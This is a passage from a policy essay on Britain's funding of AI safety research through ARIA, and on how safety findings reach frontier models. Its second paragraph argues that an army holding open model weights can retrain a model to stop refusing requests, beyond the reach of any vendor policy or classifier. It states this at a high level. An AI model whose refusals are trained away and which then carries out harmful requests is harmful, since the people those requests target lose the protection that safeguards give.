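Britain's programs show that a government can ask for safety research without first finding a military use for it. The grants are more open than the contracts, since anyone can read ARIA's goals and use the tools it funds. But the money goes mostly to people who don't train frontier models. If they find a better way to supervise AI, Britain would need a purchase condition, a law or a developer's goodwill to get it into the next model. So far Britain has relied mostly on goodwill, and has not made its own purchases depend on the safety work it funds.

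Open models weaken the link between military buying and frontier development in every country. They also remove the developer's ability to refuse military requests. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could happen only because Anthropic controlled the next version of Claude. An army with its own copy of an open model can train it to stop refusing requests, and no vendor's policy, classifier or embedded safety researcher can prevent this.
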